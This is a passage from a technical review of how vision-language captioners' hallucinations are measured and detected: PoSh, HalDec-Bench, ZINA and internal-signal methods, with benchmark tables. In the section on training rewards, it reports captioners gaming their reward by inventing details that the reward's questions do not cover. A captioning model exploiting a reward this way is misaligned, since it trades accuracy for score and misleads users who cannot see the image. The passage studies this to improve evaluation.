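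4. It averages the answers. The caption's elements, checked against the reference, give a score for mistakes. The reference's elements, checked against the caption, give a score for omissions. High scores are good in both cases.

The printed formula for the averages covers only objects. Ananthram and colleagues presumably mean it to cover all elements, because otherwise a false relation would not affect the mistakes score.

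Take the first harbour caption, which puts the black dog beside the boat. The reference says that the dog is in the boat and that a red bucket is beside it. PoSh finds the dog and the boat in the reference, and then asks whether the reference describes the relation between them as "beside". The answer is an average weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives 80% to 1, 15% to 2 and 5% to 3, the relation scores

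$$0.80 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 3 = 1.25$$

The reference contains the word "beside", but in relation to the bucket. Because the question names the dog and the boat, the model has a good chance of detecting that "beside" doesn't relate the two. Whether the reference uses "in a boat" or "aboard a small vessel" also doesn't matter, as long as the model can interpret both.

PoSh also checks whether the caption describes the dog as in the boat, so the same error lowers the omissions score too and is counted twice.

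Averaging also brings back dilution. The harbour caption has 16 elements, so a relation that scores 1.25 instead of 5 lowers the mistakes score by 0.23. In a caption with 100 elements, the same relation would lower the mistakes score by 0.04. The relation's own score is 1.25 in both cases, so PoSh's list of element scores is more useful than its total for finding a single error.

### DOCENT and the human judges

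To test PoSh, Ananthram and colleagues built DOCENT, a set of 1,750 artworks from the US National Gallery of Art. The reference for each work is a description that experts had already written for accessibility, whereas D-FOIL's references come from a VLM. The DOCENT descriptions average 251 words.

Four VLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, described 100 of the works. Twenty-four art history students judged the descriptions while looking at the image and the reference. Half marked the exact words that were wrong or missing, for 300 descriptions in all. They had to mentally correct mistakes before looking for omissions, which avoids the double penalty that PoSh imposes. The other half compared 600 pairs of descriptions for mistakes, omissions and overall quality. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 for mistakes and 0.41 for omissions (1 is perfect and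 0 is chance).

The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the students' judgments of pairs.

| Metric | Compares the caption with | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption length | Nothing | −0.27 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| SPICE | Reference | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| CAPTURE | Reference | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | Reference | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
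| DCScore | Image and reference | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 as judge | Reference | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 as judge | Image | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 as judge | Image and reference | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| PoSh | Reference | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The most informative comparison is with Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same family as PoSh's language model and is more than twice as large. Its correlation on mistakes was 0.28 when it graded the descriptions directly. The smaller model reached 0.52 with PoSh's questions, so the list of claims evidently helps a lot. PoSh also clearly beats the two graph-matching metrics.

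For hallucinations, though, the relevant column is mistakes, where GPT-5 does better with only the image than PoSh does with an expert's reference. Ananthram and colleagues write that DCScore, the claim-based metric from *Painting with Words*, predicts mistakes best. That is true in their main table, which leaves out the versions of GPT-5 that received the image, but not in the full results in their appendix. PoSh's advantage is on omissions.

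PoSh shows less of an advantage on CapArena's everyday photographs. It reproduces 59.2% of people's choices between captions, barely more than a rule that always prefers the longer caption. But it ranks the captioning models much better than caption length does, with a Kendall correlation of 0.80 against 0.58.

### How parser and verifier errors combine

PoSh can flag a false relation only if the parser extracts it and attaches it to the right objects, and the language model then answers a question about it correctly. Ananthram and colleagues tested the parser and the language model separately. On ten descriptions they annotated by hand, the parser's average F1 was 0.892. On 620 questions from two pairs of texts, the language model's F1 was 0.852.

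Multiplying these gives 0.76, but the figure for relations is lower. The parser found 79.4% of them, and of those, 85.0% had the right subject and 92.6% the right object. Depending on how much these errors overlap, between 62% and 67% of relations reach the verifier intact. The verifier has an F1 of 0.941 when checking a caption's claims against the reference, and 0.754 in the other direction. If it caught 94% of the false relations that reached it, PoSh would catch roughly 60% of all false relations. This estimate is rough because F1 isn't a detection rate and the samples are tiny.

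Parser errors can also cause false alarms, as they do when a metric matches graphs.

PoSh had an F1 of 0.580 for finding the words the students marked as mistakes, compared with 0.503 for random guessing and 0.514 for comparing graph elements by embedding. Its F1 for omissions was 0.680. These are the best results over all possible thresholds, so a user who had to fix a threshold in advance might do worse. PoSh points to specific words, which SPICE's total score doesn't, but the words it flags as mistakes are often the wrong ones.

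The main reason is probably the difference in what was checked, rather than the parser or the verifier. The verifier checks whether the reference states a claim, while the students marked what was false of the picture. When the harbour caption mentions the bicycle behind the jetty, PoSh treats it as a mistake because the reference leaves it out. PoSh would also give a 5 to an umbrella that appears in both texts but not in the picture. Ananthram and colleagues list correct details missing from the reference as one cause of the verifier's errors, alongside too much tolerance for interpretive language.

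Coreference also remains a weak point. In the harbour caption with two dogs, PoSh can generate separate questions about "the white dog" and "the black dog", and so detect whether the captioner has swapped them. But the coreference model linked only 92.5% of the objects to the right first mention. If it merges the two dogs, the questions will be about a dog that neither text describes.

### PoSh as a training reward

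A metric's blind spots matter more when a model is trained to score well on it. Ananthram and colleagues trained two versions of the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 DOCENT images, one to imitate the expert descriptions and the other by reinforcement learning with PoSh's score as the reward.

Seven graduate students then compared the two versions' descriptions of 40 artworks on a scale from −2 (PoSh version much worse) to 2 (much better). The PoSh version made more mistakes (average score −0.243) but left out less (0.432), and it scored 0.135 on overall quality. The judges agreed poorly on mistakes (alpha 0.235) and overall quality (0.184), so only the result for omissions is reasonably firm. The comparison also left out the untrained model, so the PoSh version made more mistakes than the version trained by imitation, but not necessarily more than the model made before training.

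A likely reason, as with F1, is that a doubtful detail is worth adding if it has a fair chance of matching the reference. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a stronger version of this effect in *CCCaption*. When they rewarded a captioner only for including the answers to questions about the image, the reward kept rising late in training while the captions became markedly less correct. The captioner could invent details that the questions didn't cover without losing reward. They therefore added a second reward, for which a VLM checks each claim in the caption against the image.

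Training can adjust the balance between hallucinations and missing facts. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains captioners with penalties for individual errors. With equal penalties for all errors, captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. With double weight on the most severe errors, they averaged fewer hallucinations (1.32) but more missing facts (0.92).

### Putting the questions to the image

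Checking the caption's claims against the photograph would avoid penalizing the bicycle. Ananthram and colleagues chose to use references instead, partly because a checker and a captioner built from similar components may make the same mistakes, which could endanger people who can't see the image. Most of the 2026 methods still use the image.

Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, stay closest to PoSh's design. They convert a caption into a scene graph and check every element against the image with two models. Two object detectors look for each object, and if they disagree, two VLMs decide. The same VLMs check the attributes and relations of the objects that passed. They label an element true or hallucinated only if both models agree, and ambiguous otherwise. When LLaVA-1.5-13B corrected its captions with this feedback, the share of captions containing a hallucinated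 object fell from 50.4% to 25.4%.

Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on corrected captions had roughly the opposite effect to PoSh's reward. On AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 32.5% to 12.6%, but coverage of the objects in the image also fell, from 50.5% to 40.8%. Accuracy on questions about relations rose from 58.5% to 66.6%. Lim and colleagues didn't test attributes and relations in scenes with several similar objects, so describing the two dogs could still be a problem.

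Other methods do without a graph. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) has a language model split the caption into short statements, and asks a VLM "True or False?" about each one with the image. The hallucination score is

$$h = -\log\big(\max(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}},\ \epsilon)\big)$$

where *ε* is a small constant that keeps the logarithm defined. A statement with probabilities of 0.70 for true and 0.20 for false scores 0.69, and one that the VLM considers more likely false than true gets the maximum. The instructions in *IntroConformal* (2026) show what such a split has to take care of. Every claim must make sense without pronouns, and hedges have to go, so "he may be holding an umbrella" becomes a plain claim that he is holding one. That makes the claim testable, at the price of treating a cautious captioner like a confident one.

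Access to the image doesn't guarantee good answers. Davidsonian Scene Graph also answers its questions from the image, yet its correlation with DOCENT's judgments of mistakes was only 0.09. It was designed for prompts of up to three sentences. Relations are particularly hard to check, and Patil and colleagues added evidence for them from a model that extracts a scene graph from the image and from the positions of the objects' bounding boxes. On 60 yes/no questions about position, two per image, the share of images with both answers correct rose from 36.7% to 60.0%. Bounding boxes can show whether one object is left or right of another, but not whether the dog is in front of the boat or behind it.

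The claim being checked may also bias the checker. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wakeboarder whose tow rope leads out of the picture. A VLM attached the rope to a boat when asked for a description, but listed the rope's source as out of view when asked for single facts. Zhao, Yu and colleagues therefore have the model list facts from the image before there is any caption, then compare that list with one taken from the caption. PoSh could have a similar problem, since its verifier receives the whole caption along with the reference when it scores mistakes.

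However, comparing two lists brings back soft matching. Zhao and colleagues score a pair of triples by averaging the similarity of their three parts. If "beside" and "in" have a similarity of 0.6, the false triple (dog, beside, boat) scores 0.87 against the true triple (dog, in, boat). They also penalize contradictions, but as they describe it, the penalty applies when the subject and relation match and the final object differs. Here the object matches and the relation differs, so the false triple would largely avoid the penalty.

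Questions can also be written from the image and answered from the caption. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has about 50 questions per image, which a language model answers from the caption alone or marks as unanswerable. *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 74, each tied to a region of the image. Like Zhang and colleagues' questions about relations, these mainly test for omissions.

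References are still useful when claims are checked against the image. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) checks a caption's claims against the image and uses the reference only to find omissions, so mentioning the bicycle isn't penalized. *ClaimDiff-RL* also uses the reference to find possible errors. Its judge, Gemini 3 Pro, lists the differences between the caption and the reference, then checks the image to see which is right. On 160 images, the judge reported 1.52 hallucinations per caption with a human reference and 0.97 without one. Some of the additional reports may be false alarms, since experts who checked about 300 of the judge's labels found 87% of them correct. But a judge with only the image has to choose which of a long caption's claims to examine, and it probably misses some false ones.

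## Detectors that compare each sentence with the image

A VLM can check a single sentence against a photograph without a reference caption. Its accuracy depends mainly on which captioner wrote the sentence, because the mistakes of strong captioners are much harder to detect than those of weak ones.

### The sentences in HalDec-Bench

Saito and colleagues built HalDec-Bench to test detectors on errors that models actually make. It has about 104,300 labelled sentences, 87,500 correct and 16,800 incorrect. Ten captioners wrote about 93,000 of the sentences. The rest are prompts given to five image generators, and the detector has to judge whether each generated image matches its prompt.

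Crowd workers labelled each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown. Votes from workers who had done well in a pilot counted for more. If one of these trusted workers, or any two workers, called a sentence incorrect, the researchers checked it.

Each incorrect sentence also has an error type, and its wrong words are marked. An "object" error gives something in the image the wrong name, while an "illusion" describes something that isn't there. Calling the harbour dog a cat would be an object error, and mentioning the umbrella would be an illusion.

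To test a VLM as a detector, the researchers gave it the image and a single sentence and asked it to score the sentence's correctness from 0 to 100. They calculated AUROC, where 50% is chance, separately for each captioner's sentences. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | ShareGPT's captions | Llama-4's | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini 3 Pro's | Average, eight captioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
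| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 83.0% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 78.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 60.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 73.0% | 69.7% | 64.1% | 55.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-4, 400 billion parameters | 81.1% | 64.7% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| TripletCLIP | 50.7% | 50.9% | 53.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% | 52.0% |

TripletCLIP is a version of CLIP trained to recognize how objects and attributes combine, but it performs close to chance. BLIP, another image-text matching model, averages 52.6%.

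Gemini 3 Pro has the best average, but it is the newest detector in the test and dates from November 2025, so the table can't show which model is best in late 2026. Newer detectors probably score higher on these sentences, though newer captioners probably make subtler mistakes.

The scores in the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro columns are based on only about 145 and 190 incorrect sentences, respectively, so each has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus four or five percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 54.2% on its own captions is barely distinguishable from chance.

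### Why scores fall from FOIL to GPT-4o

GPT-5-mini has an AUROC of 94.6% on FOIL, the set of captions with one swapped noun, but only 69.7% on GPT-4o's sentences. It scores 84.6% on HAT, the small set of real errors by older captioners, and 81.5% on ShareGPT's sentences. About ten points of the drop between FOIL and GPT-4o's sentences therefore come with the move from planted errors to real ones, and most of the rest comes with the move to a stronger captioner. This split is approximate because the sets also differ in caption length and vocabulary.

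A strong captioner avoids the mistakes that are easy to see, so its remaining errors tend to be wrong details in otherwise accurate sentences. The hallucinated sentences may also sound natural, since Llama-4 assigned them higher probabilities than the correct ones.

A VLM's general ability imperfectly predicts its skill at this task. The largest Qwen3 model tested scores higher than Llama-4 on MMMU, a benchmark of exam-style questions about images, but averages 68.8% here, below Llama-4's 72.1%.

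Averaging the scores of two detectors often helps. Averaging GPT-5-mini and the smaller Llama-4 gives an AUROC of 73.9% on GPT-4o's captions, slightly above GPT-5 alone. Averaging ten answers from the smaller Llama-4, each with its own written reasoning, raises its AUROC on the same captions from 71.1% to 75.0%. Averaging helps little when both detectors miss a subtle mistake, and GPT-5-mini and Llama-4 together reach only 57.9% on Gemini 3 Pro's captions.

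### Using the scores on whole captions

Even a detector with an AUROC of 80% raises many false alarms, because most sentences are correct. One example is Gemini 3 Pro checking GPT-4o's captions, where 8.2% of sentences contain an error. If its scores for correct and incorrect sentences follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that catches 60% of the errors would also flag about 17% of the correct sentences. Out of 1,000 sentences, it would flag 49 of the 82 incorrect ones and about 150 correct ones, so only one flag in four would be right.

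The false alarms also add up over a caption. If they were independent, about two-thirds of entirely correct six-sentence captions would have at least one flagged sentence, so using such a detector to approve or reject whole captions would mean rejecting most of the correct ones.

The same scores are more useful for selecting training data, where losing some correct sentences is acceptable. Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that the smaller Llama-4 rated highest. This cut the error rate from 8.2% to 5.0%, even though Llama-4's AUROC on those captions was only 67.8%. They also fine-tuned CLIP on about a million captions that a Qwen3 detector had selected from five million. The resulting model beat one trained on a random selection on three of four image-text matching tests.

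### Errors that detectors tend to accept

GPT-4o and Llama-4 both give higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, although neither receives the sentence's position. This is partly justified because opening sentences are more reliable, but incorrect opening sentences also get higher scores than incorrect later ones. Saito and colleagues suggest that VLMs favour the general overviews that captions usually open with, perhaps because such sentences are abundant in training data. High scores for incorrect opening sentences are a particular problem because later sentences may build on the mistake.

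Detectors can also be less likely to flag errors in captions they generated themselves. GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 perform about equally well on captions from the other seven captioners, averaging 67.1% and 66.5%. On GPT-4o's captions, GPT-4o scores only 58.2%, compared with 66.1% for Qwen2.5. Familiar wording could explain this, but GPT-4o may also misinterpret the same part of the image both when it writes the caption and when it checks it.

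The evidence of self-preference is weaker for the two strongest detectors. GPT-5 ranks second on its own captions, behind Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro does poorly on its own captions, but so does every other detector tested, and none exceeds 62.2%. Saito and colleagues count Gemini's result as self-preference, though much of it must reflect how hard those errors are to detect.

Errors in direction and number are the most likely to get high correctness scores. A sentence with a direction error might describe a person as facing left when they face right. Saito and colleagues' examples of overconfident answers also include mistakes about the position of objects and the relations between them. Their comparison of error types uses only the average score for incorrect sentences. A detector that gave high scores to all sentences about direction, true or false, would also have a high average, so the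 average can't distinguish poor perception from a tendency to score any such sentence highly.

### What a sentence loses on its own

HalDec-Bench takes its sentences from multi-sentence captions but has the detector judge each one alone. This is a problem for a sentence like "A black dog sits in it", which follows "A boat floats beside the jetty" in one of the harbour captions. If the dog is in a crate on the jetty, the caption is wrong, but the sentence by itself is true of the photograph. Such a detector also can't find contradictions between sentences.

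Saito and colleagues added all the preceding sentences to the prompt. GPT-5-mini's AUROC rose by 1.1 points on ShareGPT's captions but fell by 0.7 on LLaVA-NeXT's and 1.6 on CogVLM's. Llama-4's fell by 3.7 points on CogVLM's captions, and the model more often gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The researchers conclude that context can interfere with judging the target sentence.

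That may be true of these models, but the experiment provides little evidence about errors that depend on an earlier sentence. Saito and colleagues observe that many of the sentences can stand alone, so even a large gain on the others might hardly change the overall score. Separate results for sentences with a pronoun or a phrase like "the other dog" would be more informative. Testing captions in which each sentence is plausible but the links between them are wrong would also help.

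### Finding the wrong words

When a detector flags a sentence, the reader still has to find the error. In another test, Saito and colleagues gave VLMs sentences that contained an error, told them so, and asked them to mark it. An answer counted as correct if the words marked by both the model and the annotators made up at least 30% of all the words marked by either.

If the annotators marked only "beside" in the harbour sentence "There is a black dog beside a boat", a model that marks "beside a boat" passes because one of its three words overlaps, while a model that marks the whole sentence fails because only one of eight does. Even with this generous rule, only 24.2% of the passages marked by the best model, the larger Llama-4, were correct on average. But the test included only four models, none newer than Llama-4, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro would do.

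ZINA, the system that Wada and colleagues developed with VisionHall, marks the wrong words, names the type of error and suggests a replacement. Unlike the detectors above, it receives a human reference caption as well as the image. Wada and colleagues argue that the image alone isn't enough for reliable detection. ZINA works in three steps:

1. A VLM lists the words it considers wrong, with a type for each.
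2. A simple program puts tags around those words in the original caption.
3. A second VLM reviews each tagged word in context, and either corrects it or returns it unchanged.

The second step is meant to avoid two problems in earlier systems, which had a language model copy the whole caption and insert tags. A single misplaced tag could spoil the rest of the output, and the model sometimes changed correct words.

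On VisionHall's 400 test captions, ZINA has an F1 of 45.2% for finding and classifying wrong words, compared with 29.4% for GPT-4o and 16.9% for the 90-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. ZINA uses Qwen2.5-VL-72B for both of its models, so results for other versions of that VLM show where ZINA's gain comes from.

| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Copying and tagging in one step | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra training | 21.3% | 35.2% |
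| Trained on VisionHall | 21.9% | 45.2% (ZINA) |

Separating the steps adds about 14 points without any training. Training then adds another ten, but it does almost nothing for the one-step version.

It is less clear how much ZINA relies on the image. When GPT-4o does the task in one step, adding the image to the reference raises its score only from 27.0% to 29.4%. When it works in separate steps, the image raises its score from 21.9% to 31.8%. Wada and colleagues give no result for ZINA without the reference, so its score of 45.2% can't be compared with those of detectors that are given only the image.

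The ZINA paper breaks down results by error type for HalLoc, a dataset in which GPT-4 inserted the errors, but not for VisionHall. On HalLoc, it compares ZINA with HalLocalizer, a classifier that labels each token.

| Error type in HalLoc | ZINA, F1 | HalLocalizer, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Attribute | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Relation | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Scene | 0.92 | 0.76 |

ZINA performs worst on relations, the only category in which another system outperforms it. Its training data, VisionHall, may be part of the reason, because the instructions for inserting relation errors allow changes only to prepositions of place, such as "on" to "under". The data may therefore contain no examples of a wrong verb, such as "holding" in place of "wearing", labelled as a relation error.

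Wada and colleagues also report that ZINA misses many errors, perhaps because the reviewing model is too cautious. The quality of its corrections is hard to judge from the scores. ZINA scores 66.1 on a CLIP-based measure of how well the edited captions fit the image and the reference, while a small LLaVA model that detects almost nothing scores 64.0. Editing leaves most of a caption unchanged, so correcting a few words hardly affects the score.

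A detector can also learn to mark words without a reference. Basak, De and Desarkar (2026), in *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning*, trained small VLMs to list the wrong words in captions of drone photographs. They report that GPT-4 and GPT-5 do poorly on these images, which have many tiny objects and an unusual viewpoint, so good results on everyday photographs may not carry over. When another model used the detected words to correct the captions, the share of hallucinated objects, as measured by CHAIR, fell by 60.7%. Deleting doubtful objects would also lower that share, so the drop does not by itself show that the corrections were right.

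### Signals from inside the captioner

The values a captioner computes as it writes may help detect its mistakes. For the word "umbrella", these include the word's probability, attention weights over the image and the text, and a vector at each layer. A detector can turn these values into a score without another model, but it needs access to the captioner's internals, which companies don't offer for models like GPT-5.

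The method of Park and Li (2025), in *GLSIM*, compares vectors. It first finds the parts of the image most closely associated with the word. To do this, it passes the vector of each image patch through the captioner's output layer, which normally predicts words, and picks the *K* patches that give "umbrella" the highest probability. The score is then

$$s = w\cos(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{o}) + (1-w)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{o})$$

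where **o** is the vector for the object word, **v**ᵢ are those of the chosen patches, and **r** is the vector at the end of the prompt, which summarizes the scene. For LLaVA-1.5, *K* is 32 and *w* is 0.6. If an umbrella fits the scene with a similarity of 0.5 but its best patches average only 0.1, it scores 0.34. A boat with values of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.46 and is more likely to be real.

Park and Li show why they use both parts. In a picture of a birthday party, a captioner invented a dining table that suited the scene, and only the patches showed that it wasn't there. In a picture of a motorcycle, the patches seemed to support an invented handbag, probably because of the leather seat, but a handbag didn't suit the scene.

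With LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO photographs, GLSim separates real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 83.7%, compared to 75.4% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The next table compares hallucinated objects with other kinds of error.

| Captioner | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.7% | 77.2% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 84.8% | 78.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1% | 74.1% | 69.0% |

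GLSim scores lowest on relations with all three captioners. For a phrase like "a dog beside a boat", Park and Li average the scores of its words. The dog and the boat are both in the picture, so their words should score well even if the relation is wrong. "Beside" would have to lower the average by itself, and it isn't clear which patches of an image should match that word.

The figures for attributes and relations are also less reliable than those for objects, because GPT-4o supplied their labels. GPT-4o is a mediocre detector on HalDec-Bench, with an AUROC of 72.6% on LLaVA-NeXT's captions. Any errors it missed when labeling would count as correct.

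GLSim's main practical advantage is speed. It takes 1.6 seconds per image, including writing the caption, while a method that uses LLaVA-1.5-13B to check the finished caption takes 9.3 seconds. Park and Li report an accuracy of 81.8% for GLSim and 78.6% for the LLaVA method. But about 78% of the objects that the captioner mentioned were real, so a detector that accepted every object would be almost as accurate as the LLaVA method and only about four points less accurate than GLSim.

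### When a word's position does the work

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, and an internal signal may reflect little more than an object's position. In an October 2026 study, Chen and colleagues compared seven internal-signal methods with a rule that scores an object only by its position. Averaged over six VLMs, the rule had an AUROC of 79.7%, or 80.5% when they divided position by caption length. The best of the seven methods, SVAR, which measures attention to the image, had an AUROC of 81.3%.

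To test whether the methods depend on position, they removed the sentences before an object and recalculated its score. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removes their content but keeps the object late in the caption. The difference between the two shows how much of the change in score comes from position. The table gives this share for LLaVA-1.5-13B, along with the effect of a blank grey image on the same model.

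| Method | Signal | Average AUROC | Change due to position | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | Attention to earlier caption words | 81.2% | 98% | Hardly changes |
| SVAR | Attention to the image | 81.3% | 93% | Hardly changes |
| GLSim | Similarity to the scene and to patches | 79.5% | 67% | Falls to just above chance |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity to the closest patch | 73.2% | 20% | Falls to just above chance |

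In the blank-image test, Chen and colleagues kept the original caption and labels. A method that depends on the image should then lose its ability to tell real objects from hallucinated ones. SVAR and PAS kept most of that ability, so on this model they work largely without visual evidence. GLSim relies on both position and the image. Its results vary by captioner, from 64.7% with Qwen3-VL-8B to 86.3% with InstructBLIP.

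An object's position in the caption stops being a useful sign of hallucination when the user asks for a different order. Chen and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, which someone who can't see the picture could plausibly request. Hallucinated objects then appeared much earlier. SVAR and PAS fell to near chance, while GLSim and Contextual Lens held up better. Position may work in ordinary captions because captioners describe large, prominent objects first and doubtful ones later.

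The methods that use attention or internal vectors also seem to help mainly with errors that come from the preceding text. Chen and colleagues checked whether the captioner still predicted a hallucinated word when it had a blank image and the same preceding text. If it did, the text alone was probably enough to produce the word. The internal methods clearly beat simple word probabilities on these errors, but had no consistent advantage on errors that depended on the image, such as a mast mistaken for an umbrella.

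A classifier trained on position and all seven scores reached an AUROC of 89%, compared with 83% for position alone. Adding SVAR or PAS to position didn't improve detection, but adding the other methods did, including the word probabilities that perform poorly by themselves. CHAIR supplied the labels, so these figures cover only objects and don't show whether an internal signal can expose the dog's false position.

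### Compared with graph-based scores

None of these methods replaces the others, because they need different things and miss different errors.

| Approach | What it needs | What it can locate | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM judging each sentence | The image and a strong VLM | A sentence | Accepts subtle errors and some of its own; can't resolve links to earlier sentences |
| ZINA | The image, a human reference and two large trained models | Words, with a type and a correction | Misses many errors; weakest on relations |
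| Internal signals | The captioner's internals | An object word | Can rely on position; weaker on relations |
| Graph score, such as SPICE | A reference and a parser | Triples that don't match, though the score itself is one number | Penalizes true details that the reference omits; accepts errors that the reference shares |

A graph score may be the better check for relations that are hard to see in the photograph but are covered by a careful human reference, because it only compares the caption with that reference.

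Coreference resolution, which PoSh uses to join sentences, could also help sentence detectors. Once references are resolved, a VLM could judge "a black dog sits in the boat" from the image without reading the rest of the caption.

Sentence detectors would also respond differently than SPICE to the deletions in D-FOIL. Suppose a caption's score is that of its lowest-rated sentence. Deleting a random sentence from a nine-sentence caption then raises the score only if that sentence was the lowest, which happens one time in nine. Otherwise the two captions tie. SPICE rises whenever the deleted triple was unmatched, even if it was true. Ranking most D-FOIL pairs correctly would therefore be stronger evidence of detecting false claims for a sentence detector than for SPICE. FLEUR's 18.0% on D-FOIL doesn't show how a sentence detector would do, because FLEUR scored each caption as a whole.
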